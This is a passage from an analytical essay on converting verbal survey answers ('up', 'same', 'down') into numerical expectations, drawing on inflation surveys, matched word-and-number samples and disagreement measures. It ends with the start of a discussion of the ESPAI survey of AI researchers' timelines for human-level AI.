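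A firm's previous answers mattered much more than its turnover in predicting its current answer. For a firm that has flat turnover and answered "same" two months ago, the estimated chance of answering "up" when the overall balance is zero is 18% if it answered "same" last month, 54% if it answered "up" and 4% if it answered "down". Turnover growth of 10% in the previous month would raise the 18% only to 20%. Some of this persistence is legitimate, because consecutive monthly surveys ask about overlapping periods.

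The CBI answers added almost no information about current-month turnover beyond what past turnover provided. Forecasts of each firm's turnover growth had a correlation of 0.564 with actual growth without the answers and 0.565 with them.

Lui, Mitchell and Weale (2011), in *The utility of expectational data*, found that firms' expectations were rational forecasts of the words they later used to describe their output, but not of the figures they reported. The working paper version concluded that the expectations contained no signal about the figures, although the reports about the past did. One explanation discussed in the published article is that firms lose information when they reduce a number to one of three answers.

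This is awkward for the regression approach, which estimates its coefficients from informative reports and applies them to expectations that may be uninformative. Still, a good conversion should reproduce a firm's forecast even when the forecast is bad, and researchers can test this only by comparing the result with the firm's own numerical forecast.

In *Quantifying Qualitative Survey Data with Panel Data Structure*, Botsis, Görtz and Sakellaris (2024) extended Pesaran's approach to individual firms. They counted the months in a year in which each firm expected its sales to rise or fall, and related these counts to the annual sales growth in its accounts. For a small group of British manufacturers, they also had the firms' own annual numerical forecasts. They compared the errors in these forecasts with the forecast errors implied by their conversion, and report that the comparison confirmed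 the method's accuracy. Their main application covers 799 Greek manufacturers, for which they had no numerical forecasts.

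## Economists asked where their thresholds lie: the Ifo World Economic Survey

In July 2004 the ifo Institute asked the economists in its World Economic Survey how large a change in inflation they would have to expect before answering "higher" or "lower". Steffen Henzel and Timo Wollmershäuser used the replies to convert the survey's answers into numbers without assuming that expectations are right on average. The Carlson–Parkin method, which makes that assumption, gave impossible thresholds for half of the countries they studied.

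### Thresholds below zero

The survey reached about 1,100 experts in 90 countries, but some national panels were tiny, with Greece's averaging six replies. Henzel and Wollmershäuser therefore applied the Carlson–Parkin method to six countries with larger panels, using the 53 quarterly surveys from July 1991 to July 2004. The table lists the resulting values of λ, the change in the inflation rate that experts supposedly had to expect before they stopped answering "about the same". The last column leaves out one extreme survey in each of three countries.

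| Country | λ, all surveys | λ, without the extreme survey |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.27 | – |
| Japan | 0.72 | – |
| Italy | 0.65 | −8.19 |
| France | −0.61 | 1.94 |
| UK | −0.94 | −0.66 |
| US | −0.23 | – |

The German and Japanese values are plausible. In July 1993, when German inflation was 4.38%, 4 of 36 experts expected it to rise, 8 expected no change and 24 expected a fall. With λ at 0.27, the formula converts these answers into an expected fall of 0.56 points, to 3.8%. (The working paper prints 3.42%, apparently a misprint.)

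A negative λ puts the upper threshold below the lower one, so it can't describe how anyone answers. With the US value of −0.23, the formula converts the 40/50/10 split into an expected fall of 0.15 points, even though far more experts answer "higher" than "lower". It also gives an impossible standard deviation of −0.30.

The unbiasedness assumption causes this. Because ifo asks about changes in the inflation rate, λ here is the average actual change divided by the average of the survey ratio, (f + r) / (f − r). The ratio is positive when experts lean toward "higher". Inflation fell slightly on average in all six countries. Where experts also leaned toward "lower", as in Germany, both averages are negative and λ is positive. But American experts kept predicting higher inflation in the early 1990s while it was falling. Suppose inflation fell by 0.1 points on average and the ratio averaged 0.4.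 Then λ is −0.1 / 0.4 = −0.25, and the method turns every predicted rise into a predicted fall.

Reversing the American answers was unwarranted, because it produces a series that points the wrong way more often than the original. *Inflation Dynamics and the Role of Inflation Expectation Formation* (Henzel, 2008) reports that when the US panel leaned toward a rise, inflation was higher six months later 55% of the time. When the panel predicted a fall, it was right 57% of the time. German experts did better, at 73% for both.

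### One panel of sixteen

As with British output, λ is fragile because it is one average near zero divided by another. In Italy the extreme survey was that of July 1996, when all 16 respondents gave the same answer, producing a ratio of about −14. The two Italian values of λ imply that the ratios from the other 52 surveys nearly cancel out, adding up to about +1, while the actual changes in inflation add up to about −8.4 points. λ has a plausible value of 0.65 (−8.4 / −13) only when July 1996 is included. Without it, λ is −8.4 divided by roughly 1, which is how Henzel and Wollmershäuser arrived at −8.19.

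In France the sign changed in the other direction. The extreme survey there was the one from October 2000, in which only one expert answered "about the same". Leaving it out raises λ from −0.61 to 1.94, so an expert would have to expect inflation to rise from 2% to nearly 4% before answering "higher". The British λ stays negative either way. Henzel and Wollmershäuser saw no reason why economists in different countries should perceive changes in inflation so differently.

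### Letting the thresholds move

The method also uses a single λ for thirteen years. In 1988 the economist Seitz proposed letting the upper and lower thresholds each vary over time, and estimated them with a Kalman filter, which tracks quantities that can't be observed directly. Each quarter, the filter starts from the previous estimates of both thresholds. It calculates the change in inflation implied by these thresholds and the new answers, then adjusts the thresholds if the result differs from a target. The adjustment is larger if the analyst assumes that the thresholds are unstable, and smaller if the target is assumed to be noisy.

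The target should be the change that experts expected, but that is what the analyst is trying to find out. Seitz instead used respondents' reports about the past, much as Pesaran did. The ifo survey had no question about the past, so Henzel used the change in inflation that actually followed. The estimated thresholds had the right signs in nearly every country, averaging −0.27 and 0.21 in Germany and −0.75 and 0.25 in the US. They also varied a lot over time, which Henzel took as a hint that constant thresholds are unrealistic.

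However, this again assumes that the experts were right. If they expected inflation to rise by half a point and it stayed flat, the filter would attribute the mismatch to a change in their thresholds rather than to a forecasting error. Some of the estimated changes in thresholds may therefore be changes in the experts' errors.

Seitz also assumed that thresholds follow a random walk, in which each quarter's value is the previous one plus a random step. Nardo (2003), in *The Quantification of Qualitative Survey Data*, objected that no economic or psychological theory supports this assumption. A random walk has no normal level to return to, so a threshold could in principle drift to 5 points or below zero.

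Psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli, suggests a more systematic pattern. Under the Weber–Fechner law, the smallest change a person notices is proportional to the starting level. Someone who can just feel 20 grams added to one kilogram would need 200 grams added to ten kilograms. If economists judge inflation the same way, one who starts to call it "higher" at 2.5% when the current rate is 2% might use the word only from 12.5% when the current rate is 10%.

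Henzel and Wollmershäuser let the threshold in the Carlson–Parkin method vary with inflation by replacing λ with γ times the current inflation rate. They estimated γ at 0.05 for Germany, which gives a threshold of 0.2 percentage points when inflation is 4%. Their estimate was about ten times as large for Japan, at 0.52, and negative for Britain (−3.44) and the United States (−0.09). They still estimated γ by assuming that expectations were unbiased, so the method kept the problems that assumption causes.

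Earlier evidence had counted against the law. In *The psychophysics of inflation*, Batchelor (1986) studied consumers in eight European Community countries between 1974 and 1982, and estimated that thresholds were *smaller* when inflation was higher. He also rejected constant thresholds. But he estimated the thresholds with the Carlson–Parkin method, so consumers' forecasting errors could have distorted his results too.

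### Three extra questions

The July 2004 questionnaire asked for the thresholds directly. It contained three blanks for the expert to fill in:

1. the current inflation rate;
2. the rate that expected inflation must rise above for the expert to mark "higher";
3. the rate that expected inflation must fall below for the expert to mark "lower".

An economist who writes 2%, 2.5% and 1.6% has an upper threshold of 0.5 points and a lower threshold of −0.4.

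The survey received replies from 437 experts in 78 countries, who put current inflation at anything from −1.5% to 580%. Henzel and Wollmershäuser excluded 152 of these replies from their main sample. Of the 152, 74 were incomplete, 35 put both thresholds on the same side of the current rate, and 37 gave the same figure three times. The remaining six concerned Zimbabwe, where inflation was exceptionally high. This left 285 complete replies, or 320 counting experts who gave only one threshold.

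Some of the 35 may have written the change they had in mind, such as 0.5, instead of the rate the questionnaire asked for. The 37 are harder to dismiss, because an economist who would answer "higher" at the slightest expected rise and "lower" at the slightest expected fall should give the same figure three times.

A pollster could ask a similar question about AI, such as how probable human extinction would have to be before the respondent called the risk "significant". This method requires no record of past outcomes, which is a great advantage where none exists. But the Ifo experts were answering about a published figure that they follow for a living, and a sixth of them still gave complete answers that Henzel and Wollmershäuser considered erroneous. Members of the public would probably find it harder to say whether they start calling a risk "significant" at 2% or 10%.

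### How thresholds grow with inflation

Henzel and Wollmershäuser then fitted a straight line to each set of thresholds:

upper threshold = 0.27 + 0.153 × current inflation

lower threshold = −0.23 − 0.134 × current inflation

At 2% inflation, the thresholds are 0.58 and −0.50 points, so the average expert answers "higher" when expecting more than about 2.6% and "lower" when expecting less than 1.5%. At 10% inflation, the thresholds are 1.80 and −1.57 points, and "about the same" covers expectations from 8.4% to 11.8%. The same answers can therefore reflect very different expectations. If 40% of experts answer "higher", 50% "about the same" and 10% "lower", the expected rise is 0.40 points at 2% inflation and 1.24 points at 10%.

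Both slopes differ from zero by far more than chance would explain, and Henzel and Wollmershäuser conclude that the Weber–Fechner law holds. But the original law has no constant term, and the constants here mean that thresholds grow less than proportionally with inflation. The upper threshold is 29% of the current rate when inflation is 2%, but only 18% when it is 10%. Economists facing the same inflation rate also disagree about what counts as "higher" or "lower", since the current rate accounts for only 32% of the variation in upper thresholds and 39% of the variation in lower ones.

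About 60% of the experts gave upper and lower thresholds equally far from the current rate. Another 26% needed a larger change to answer "higher" than to answer "lower", and 14% needed a larger change to answer "lower". The fitted line for the upper threshold was slightly steeper than the one for the lower threshold, but the difference was within sampling error, so Henzel and Wollmershäuser could not reject symmetry.

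That result changed when Henzel later reanalyzed the survey with looser exclusions, which left 369 upper and 352 lower thresholds, some of them zero. The slopes were again statistically indistinguishable, but the constants now differed by 0.19 points, a gap that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. In this analysis, experts needed a smaller expected change to answer "lower" than to answer "higher".

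| | Upper, at 2% inflation | Lower, at 2% inflation | Upper, at 10% inflation | Lower, at 10% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 analysis | 0.58 | −0.50 | 1.80 | −1.57 |
| 2008 analysis | 0.59 | −0.43 | 1.64 | −1.61 |

The later thresholds change the conversion only slightly. At 2% inflation, the 40/50/10 split gives an expected rise of 0.42 points, compared with 0.40 before.

### From differences between countries to changes over time

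Henzel and Wollmershäuser needed thresholds for every quarter, not just July 2004, to convert thirteen years of answers. They assumed that the lines fitted across countries also describe one country over time. If a country's inflation falls from 10% to 2%, its experts' thresholds should shrink to those of experts in a country where inflation is already 2%. Henzel and Wollmershäuser saw no reason why this assumption shouldn't hold, but the survey contains no direct evidence for it because each economist reported thresholds only once.

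Past volatility could also explain the pattern across countries. Inflation tends to be more volatile where it is high, so economists there may disregard a one-point change because they have lived through many larger ones. If so, they may keep disregarding such changes for years after inflation has fallen, and economists in a stable country may not widen their thresholds at first when inflation suddenly rises.

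Henzel checked this by adding a measure of each country's inflation history, the standard deviation of its annual inflation rates between 1973 and 1990. This measure had a statistically significant but tiny effect. For Britain, it would change each threshold by less than 0.003 points. The slopes on current inflation stayed close to their earlier values.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the check is rough. In 18 of the countries, inflation averaged more than 50% over those years. Such extreme cases can dominate a straight-line estimate and hide differences between, say, Germany and Britain.

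Another of Henzel's checks, which allowed the slopes to change at a certain inflation rate, gave a more troubling result. The upper threshold fitted best with a break at 5% inflation, staying at about 0.58 points below that rate and growing with inflation only above it. Henzel kept the straight line because the break improved the fit only slightly and he had no theory to justify the more complicated version. But inflation in the six countries was below 5% for most of the period, so this is the range that matters for the conversion. At 4% inflation, the straight line puts the upper threshold at 0.85 points, about 50% higher than the 0.56 from the version with a break. The lower threshold showed no such break.

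Asking the same economists the three questions again after inflation had changed would test whether their thresholds move. A matched sample, in which people answer repeatedly in both words and numbers, can also show this.

### Testing the experts

Converting the ifo answers also requires a starting inflation rate, because the experts predicted a change in the rate. Their answers about current inflation were closest to the official rate for the second quarter of 2004, which had just ended. Henzel and Wollmershäuser therefore added each expected change to the rate for the most recently completed quarter. The experts' answers still differed from that rate by 0.54 percentage points on average, about the size of a threshold at 2% inflation, so some experts may have answered "higher" relative to a mistaken estimate of current inflation.

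The thresholds no longer depended on past surveys, so new data would not change old estimates, and an odd panel would distort only the estimate for its own quarter. At 4% inflation, for example, the formula would convert Italy's sixteen unanimous answers into an expected inflation rate of about −7%. Henzel and Wollmershäuser neutralized such quarters in France, Italy and the UK when they tested the results. They also built a series for the whole euro area by weighting the national answer shares, and this larger panel had no empty categories to correct.

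The reported thresholds made it possible to test for bias, which the older methods rule out in advance. For the euro area, France, Germany and Japan, the average gap between actual and expected inflation was less than 0.1 points and consistent with zero. American experts overestimated inflation by 0.43 points on average, far more than chance would explain. The evidence of bias was weaker for Britain, where the average error was 0.30 points, and for Italy, where it was 0.20. In Henzel's reanalysis, the American error was 0.45 points and still clearly significant. The Italian error became significant at the usual 5% level, but the British one did not.

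The US finding is the most secure. The experts' answers leaned toward rising inflation while inflation fell on average, so any constant, symmetric thresholds with the right signs would give inflation expectations that were too high. Adam and Padula (2003), cited by Henzel and Wollmershäuser, also found biased US expectations in the 1990s, using economists' numerical forecasts.

Henzel and Wollmershäuser also tested whether the experts' expectations were efficient, meaning that nothing known at the time of the survey could have predicted their errors. Forecasts can be right on average and still fail this test, and the experts' expectations failed it in every country. Earlier errors helped to predict later ones in the euro area, France, Italy, Japan and the UK, which suggests that the experts were slow to correct their mistakes. Labor costs helped to predict errors in France, Germany and the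 US, and interest rates did so in Germany and the UK. The output gap, which measures how far the economy is running above or below its trend, didn't help anywhere, so the experts had apparently taken it into account.

Past inflation predicted the errors everywhere except Germany. Henzel and Wollmershäuser inferred that experts underestimate how slowly inflation changes. But the converted expectations depend on current inflation partly because the thresholds do. If the upper threshold is actually flat below 5%, the straight line exaggerates the expected rise when inflation is 4% and understates it when inflation is 1%. Past inflation would then predict the errors even if the experts had used everything they knew.

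## Forecasters and households who answered in both words and numbers

The ifo economists reported their thresholds, but Henzel and Wollmershäuser had no numerical forecasts from them to compare with the converted ones. A matched sample, in which the same people answer the same question in words and in numbers, allows this comparison. The analyst converts the verbal answers without using the numerical ones, then compares the two. Researchers have done this with stock market forecasters, for whom the conversion worked badly, and with American households and Swedish consumers, for whom it worked much better.

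### Stock market forecasters

Breitung and Schmeling (2013), in *Quantifying survey expectations*, studied people who forecast both the direction of the stock market and its return as a number. They converted the directions into numbers, mainly with the probability approach, and found a "surprisingly weak correlation" with the forecasters' stated returns. They traced the weak correlation to thresholds that were asymmetric and changed over time. Differences between individual forecasters seemed to play only a minor role.

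Asymmetric thresholds can change an estimate a lot. With the 40/50/10 split, thresholds of −0.2 and 0.2 give a mean expected change of 0.13. Raising only the upper threshold to 0.3 increases the mean to 0.22 for the same answers.

The formula for unequal thresholds is easier to interpret in this form:

mean = midpoint of the thresholds + half the distance between them × (f + r) / (f − r)

Here the midpoint is 0.05, half the distance is 0.25 and the survey ratio is 0.67, so the mean is 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.22. If the thresholds never move, the midpoint adds the same amount to every estimate. If an analyst wrongly assumes symmetry, the estimates will have the wrong level but still rise and fall at the right times, as long as λ is positive. Constant asymmetry therefore can't weaken a correlation by itself, though it can reverse the sign if the unbiasedness assumption produces a negative λ,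 as it did for some of the ifo panels. A correlation that is weak but not reversed suggests that the thresholds moved.

Moving thresholds can even make the converted series move in the opposite direction to the average expectation. Suppose that in a calm month forecasters expect a return of 0.5% on average, with a spread of 1 point, and call anything within 1% of zero "unchanged". About 31% answer "up" and 7% "down". In a turbulent month they expect 1% on average, with a spread of 2 points, but now call anything within 3% of zero "unchanged". Only about 16% answer "up" and 2% "down". With λ fixed at 2, the formula gives 1.0% for the calm month and 0.7% for the turbulent one, even though the average expectation has doubled.

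Such thresholds are likely for share prices. A forecaster who considers a 3% gain normal might answer "up" only above that, and her idea of normal may change with interest rates or recent returns. Her indifference interval would then extend further above zero than below it. Cunningham argued the opposite for manufacturers, so an analyst can't safely assume even the direction of the asymmetry.

Breitung and Schmeling conclude that qualitative surveys may not be very useful for obtaining quantitative forecasts, and suggest changes to how pollsters design them. But share returns may be an especially hard case. If forecasters' average expectation varies by only a few points, a small shift in thresholds can hide the changes an analyst wants to measure. Expected inflation can move much further over several decades.

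### American households and personal thresholds

The University of Michigan's Survey of Consumers asks US households about future prices in both words and percentages. Lahiri and Zhao (2015), in *Quantifying survey expectations*, used these answers to test four assumptions of the Carlson–Parkin method: that thresholds stay constant, that they are symmetric, that all households share them, and that expectations are right on average over the sample. They found strong evidence against all four.

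Their alternative was a hierarchical ordered probit. An ordinary ordered probit assumes that a normally distributed latent variable produces answers by crossing thresholds that everyone shares. The hierarchical version adds equations that let the thresholds depend on personal characteristics. Zhao (2021), in *Uncertainty and Disagreement of Inflation Expectations*, extends the model and sets out its equations, which in simplified notation are:

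expectation = average for that month + effect of personal traits + random error

lower threshold = −exp(Wβ₁)

upper threshold = lower threshold + exp(Wβ₂)

spread of the random error = exp(σ + Zβ₃)

W and Z are the person's characteristics, the β terms are the sizes of those characteristics' effects, and σ is a value that changes from month to month. The exponential function, exp, is always positive, so the lower threshold stays below zero and the upper threshold stays above the lower one. The analyst then searches for the values that make the households' answers most probable.

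Suppose two groups both expect 1.5% inflation on average, with a spread of 2 points and a lower threshold of −1. For the first group Wβ₂ is 0.69, so the upper threshold is −1 + e^0.69 ≈ 1. For the second it is 1.10, so the upper threshold is −1 + e^1.10 ≈ 2. About 60% of the first group will answer "up", compared with about 40% of the second. An analyst who gave both groups the same thresholds would conclude that the second expected less inflation.

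These explanations are hard to distinguish using verbal answers alone, because raising both of a group's thresholds by one point has the same effect on its answers as lowering its expectations by one point. Zhao's model allows the same traits to affect both thresholds and expectations. When a trait affects both, the model can separate the two effects only through the assumed form of its equations, such as the exponential function. Numerical answers provide much better evidence. If two groups state similar inflation rates but choose different words, they probably have different thresholds.

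The model also needs outside information to set its scale, because doubling every threshold, expectation and spread leaves the predicted answers unchanged. When Lahiri and Zhao replaced the unbiasedness assumption with a calibration that changed over time, the resulting series tracked the households' stated expectations particularly well over diverse periods.

The choice of calibration period affects the estimated expectations. Suppose inflation averages 8% in one decade and 2% in the next, while the Carlson–Parkin survey ratio averages 2 and then 1. Calibrating each decade separately gives a λ of 4 and then 2, and average expectations of 8% and 2%. Calibrating both together gives a λ of 3.3, because inflation averages 5% and the ratio 1.5. Average expectations are then 6.7% and 3.3%, so using a single λ reduces the estimated fall from 6 percentage points to about 3.3.

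*Quantifying Heterogeneous Survey Expectations* (Lahiri and Zhao, 2013), an earlier version of the research, matched answers in words with answers in numbers from 1979 to 2012. The more flexible model outperformed the Carlson–Parkin method, most notably during the 2008 recession. Calibrating it over a rolling window rather than the whole sample brought the converted series significantly closer to the expectations respondents stated in numbers.

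However, the inflation record may have contributed to this success along with the households' words. If people base their numerical expectations on recent inflation, any series that an analyst regularly adjusts to recent inflation will tend to resemble those expectations. Comparing the stated numbers with recent inflation alone would show how much the words added.

### Do individual differences matter?

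Lahiri and Zhao rejected the assumption that everyone has the same thresholds, while Breitung and Schmeling found that individual differences hardly mattered. Both findings can be right, because a statistical test on many households can detect differences too small to affect the average much. Even large differences can cancel out in the average if they are unrelated to what people expect.

Suppose households' inflation expectations have a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 points. Half of households answer "up" if they expect inflation above 1% and "down" if they expect it below −1%, while the other half use thresholds of 3% and −3%. Across both groups, 50% answer "up" and 3.7% answer "down". With λ set to 2, the average threshold, the formula gives exactly the true mean of 2%.

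But suppose the next survey reaches more of the sensitive households, so that 80% of respondents have thresholds at −1 and 1. The share answering "up" rises to 61%, and the share answering "down" to 5.5%. The formula now gives a mean of 2.9%, even though nobody's expectations have changed. Individual thresholds matter more when the mix of respondents changes or when an analyst compares groups. Thresholds may also vary more among households than among stock market forecasters, who follow the same market and know its usual movements.

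### Swedish consumers whose answers were out of order

In *On the accuracy of the probability method for quantifying beliefs about inflation*, Maag (2009) tested the method on Swedish consumers who described past and future inflation in both words and numbers. The method's assumptions did not hold, including the most basic one, that the answer categories are ordered. Maag's models of how people responded indicated that consumers' expectations did not rise steadily from one category to the next. Yet the converted series correlated highly with the average of the stated numbers.

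The lack of order may arise because the European Union's consumer question asks people to compare future price rises with present ones. A consumer who thinks inflation is 1% and expects 2% should answer that prices will rise faster. A consumer who thinks inflation is 8% and expects it to stay there should answer "at the same rate". That answer ranks lower, even though the expected inflation rate is four times as high.

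Such inconsistencies can cancel out in the average. If the mix of mistaken beliefs about current inflation stays much the same, more people will still choose "faster" when expectations rise. This doesn't make the conversion reliable for individuals or small groups. A high correlation doesn't prove that the level is right either, because a series that is always double the true value correlates perfectly with it.

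### Measuring disagreement

Maag found that the probability approach did less well at estimating the spread of consumers' beliefs. An index of qualitative variation, which uses only the answer shares, did better. The index starts with the chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave different answers. For three categories, the analyst multiplies this chance by 1.5, so that the index ranges from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when each answer gets a third:

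index = 1.5 × (1 − U² − S² − D²)

S is the share answering "the same". The index ignores the order of the answers, so a panel split 50–50 between "up" and "same" scores 0.75, as does one split 50–50 between "up" and "down". This is normally a weakness, because the second panel is more divided. It may have mattered little for Swedish consumers, whose answers weren't clearly ordered.

Zhao compares several measures that do use the order. Bachmann and colleagues proposed one in 2013 that codes "up" as 1, "same" as 0 and "down" as −1, then takes the standard deviation:

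√(U + D − (U − D)²)

A measure that Blair and Lacy advocated in 2000 uses cumulative shares instead. It reaches 1 when half of the respondents choose each extreme. For three answers, it is:

1 − 2 × [(D − 0.5)² + (D + S − 0.5)²]

The table applies these measures to four invented surveys, with shares listed as up/same/down. The last column gives the spread from the Carlson–Parkin formula.

| Answers | Index of qualitative variation | Blair and Lacy | Bachmann and colleagues | Carlson–Parkin spread |
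|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/80/10 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.78λ |
| 40/50/10 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.30λ |
| Equal thirds | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 2.32λ |
| 45/10/45 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 7.96λ |

The first survey ranks last on all four measures, but the order of the others depends on the measure. For example, the Carlson–Parkin spread more than triples between the third and fourth surveys, while the index of qualitative variation falls.

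The simpler measures can show whether disagreement has risen, but not whether people differ by half a percentage point or five. *Measuring disagreement in qualitative survey data* (Mokinski, Sheng and Yang, 2015) proposed measures based on the probability approach that can estimate the size of the disagreement. The version Zhao uses replaces the normal distribution with Student's t, which has thicker tails, and lets the threshold change over time. It sets the threshold's scale by comparing the survey with average inflation over the previous twelve months. For the same answer shares, doubling the threshold doubles the estimated disagreement. Zhao reports that this version was the most accurate variant on the Michigan survey's short-run inflation expectations.

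Mokinski and colleagues applied their methods to financial experts' directional forecasts from a survey by ZEW, the German institute whose inflation survey Breitung had used. The levels of disagreement they estimated were consistent with those in point forecasts. They also combined several variables into an index of overall disagreement, which could show whether experts had become more divided about the economy in general.

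Zhao goes a step further and estimates uncertainty separately from disagreement, using individual answers and personal traits. The two combine as follows:

total spread² = uncertainty² + disagreement²

If half of households expect 2% inflation and half expect 4%, disagreement, measured as a standard deviation, is 1 point. If each household's own uncertainty is 3 points, the total spread is √(9 + 1), or about 3.2 points. Zhao finds that disagreement is usually a reasonable proxy for uncertainty in the Michigan survey, but that the two diverged in important episodes such as the start of the COVID pandemic.

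This estimate of uncertainty relies on the strong assumption that differences between people with the same recorded traits reflect uncertainty, when they may actually reflect disagreement. If two neighbors of the same age, income and education hold firm but opposite views about inflation, the model will count the difference between their views as uncertainty.

### When opinion splits into two camps

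A normal curve has a single peak, so it describes polarized opinion badly. Suppose half of a panel expects inflation to rise by about 1 point and the other half expects it to fall by about as much, with a standard deviation of 0.4 within each half. If the thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5, about 45% answer "up", 45% "down" and 11% "the same".

The true standard deviation across the panel is 1.1 points, but the Carlson–Parkin formula gives 3.8. A normal curve peaks in the middle, which here is the indifference interval, so only a very wide, flat curve can put so few people there. This curve implies that 43% of the panel expects a change of more than 3 points, when almost no one does.

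The estimated mean can be just as wrong if the camps are unequal. With 70% of the panel in the first camp and 30% in the second, the true average is a rise of 0.4 points. About 63% answer "up" and 27% answer "down". The formula converts these shares into an expected rise of 1.6 points, though only about one panelist in twenty expects a rise that large.

Switching to Student's t doesn't solve the problem, because it also has a single peak. For the 45/10/45 survey in the table, a Student's t with the thicker tails used by Mokinski and colleagues gives a spread of 7.5 thresholds instead of 8. A regression approach can do better. If the analyst knows that "up" and "down" each mean about 1 point, the unequal camps convert to 0.63 − 0.27 = 0.36, close to the true 0.4.

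A normal curve fits any three shares, so the analyst could detect two camps only from numerical answers. This problem may be modest for ordinary inflation surveys. Zhao notes that neither the 2015 work with Lahiri nor the work of Mokinski and colleagues found conclusive evidence against the normal distribution. Polarization is a greater concern when people hold fundamentally different views on a question, such as whether advanced AI is dangerous at all.

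### When the numbers are a poor yardstick

All of these tests treat the stated number as the respondent's real expectation, but sometimes it isn't. Zhao warns that the same person may answer "go down" in words and then give a positive number. Someone who expects inflation to fall from 6% to 3% might do this by confusing slower price rises with lower prices.

Extreme answers also affect the average. If 95 households expect 3% inflation and five expect 50%, the mean is 5.4% and the median is 3%. *Inflation illiteracy*, an analysis of Swedish household data, found that a relatively large share of respondents gave current and expected inflation rates far from official measures. The treatment of extreme answers substantially changed the published averages. An analyst could therefore make a conversion look better or worse by choosing which numerical answers to exclude.

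Das, Lahiri and Zhao (2019), in *Inflation expectations in India*, used a large household survey that the Reserve Bank of India has run since 2005, over a period of volatile inflation. They converted households' directional answers into numbers with the hierarchical ordered probit and the balance statistic. The results tracked actual inflation better than the simple average of the households' numerical answers, which was a biased estimate of official inflation. They argue that qualitative answers filter out noise.

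As in Lolić and Sorić's comparison, though, the converted answers can track inflation well without matching what people expected. The conversion may have removed households' genuine errors along with the noise. A researcher could separate the two by asking the same households again a few days later. An expectation they actually hold should stay much the same, while a careless guess probably won't.

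Even well-run surveys can produce very different numbers. *What's happening with inflation expectations?* (Gorodnichenko and Coibion, 2025) describes a major gap between two leading surveys of US consumers. The Michigan survey has shown high expected inflation since the inflation surge, while the New York Federal Reserve's survey has shown low, stable expectations. A conversion that reproduced the Michigan numbers would look inaccurate when compared with the New York ones.

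Respondents may also have no settled expectation to recover. In *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026) point out that people are often inattentive to the economy, and that the expectations they report when asked are fragile, depend on context and are only weakly linked to their decisions. If a person forms an opinion only when the pollster asks, the latent variable may not exist before the question, whether the answer is in words or numbers.

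Numerical answers contain some clues about how seriously to take them, unlike a tick beside "up". In 2017 Binder proposed measuring uncertainty from people's tendency to round. A person who says 5% or 10% may have only a rough idea, while one who says 3.4% probably has a more precise figure in mind.

### What a matched subsample can repair

A pollster doesn't need numbers from everyone to convert a survey. Suppose 2,000 people say whether they expect prices to rise, and a random 400 of them also give a percentage. Among the 400, people who answer "up" expect 5% on average, people who answer "same" expect 1%, and people who answer "down" expect −2%. If the shares in the full sample are 60/30/10, the average expectation is:

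0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 3.1%

This resembles Pesaran's regression approach, but the values come from the respondents' own expectations rather than from official statistics. The pollster doesn't have to assume a normal distribution, symmetric thresholds or unbiased expectations.

In a single survey, the extra answers in words add only modest precision. If 2,000 people answer in words, 400 of them also give a number, and the word someone chooses accounts for 40% of the variation in the stated numbers, the combined estimate is about as precise as numerical answers from 590 people. Asking all 2,000 for a number would be more informative if they were willing to give one.

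The subsample that answers in both words and numbers is more valuable in a repeated survey. Because thresholds change, the pollster should ask for numbers again at regular intervals. If people who answer "up" expect 5% this year and 8% next year, the analyst can adjust the conversion for the change in what "up" means instead of wrongly concluding that expectations stayed the same. Numbers collected today are much less reliable for converting answers from ten years ago.

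A subsample that answers in both words and numbers can also show whether groups use the response scale differently. If men and women who state the same expected inflation rate choose different words, the analyst can estimate separate thresholds for each group without relying on the form of a hierarchical model to distinguish thresholds from beliefs. This requires enough numerical answers from each group, so pollsters planning such comparisons may need to oversample small groups.

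The order of the questions also matters. Someone who has just written "2%" may choose a word to fit it, which makes the two answers more consistent than they would otherwise be. To check whether the first answer influences the second, the pollster can ask half of the subsample for the word first and the other half for the number first, then compare the halves.

Some people will refuse to give a number. If they answer "up" more often than the rest of the subsample, the analyst can correct for this by weighting each word by its share in the full sample. But they may also mean something different by "up", and the analyst can't check this without their numbers.

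Like ifo's threshold questions, this method needs no record of outcomes, so pollsters could use it for questions about AI. They could ask some respondents to rate the risk that AI destroys humanity as "moderate" or "significant" and also to state its probability. The results would show what probabilities people attach to each word, though not whether those probabilities are accurate or whether people had them in mind before the pollster asked.

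## Researchers' dates for human-level AI: numbers that still need conversion

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks researchers for probabilities and dates, but their answers still need conversion. Each researcher gives only three points on a curve, and analysts have to turn these into a forecast for the whole group. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked, so an economist who wanted to use the survey to check numbers converted from words would first have to decide which of its numbers to believe.

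According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 she still described the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the 2023 survey was the latest with published results. Researchers answered it about a year after ChatGPT came out, and many have probably changed their minds since.

Newer surveys use other definitions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 as forecasters' median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026 on the timing of a "rapid AI progress" scenario. ESPAI covers every task, not only cognitive ones, and has different respondents, so the 2030 date doesn't measure how far researchers' own forecasts have moved since 2023.

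### Who answered

In 2023 Grace and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone they could reach who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. About 15% took part, or 2,778 people, compared with 738 from two venues in 2022. To keep the survey short, they put most questions to only a random part of the sample, so 1,714 people gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 for full automation of labor (FAOL).

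HLMI means that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL means that machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. For both questions, respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

Because 85% of the researchers did not respond, the sample could be unrepresentative. AI Impacts tried to limit this by paying respondents and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also compared respondents with non-respondents and found that people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that this group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast slightly earlier, but the choices analysts make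 after the survey can move it by decades.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

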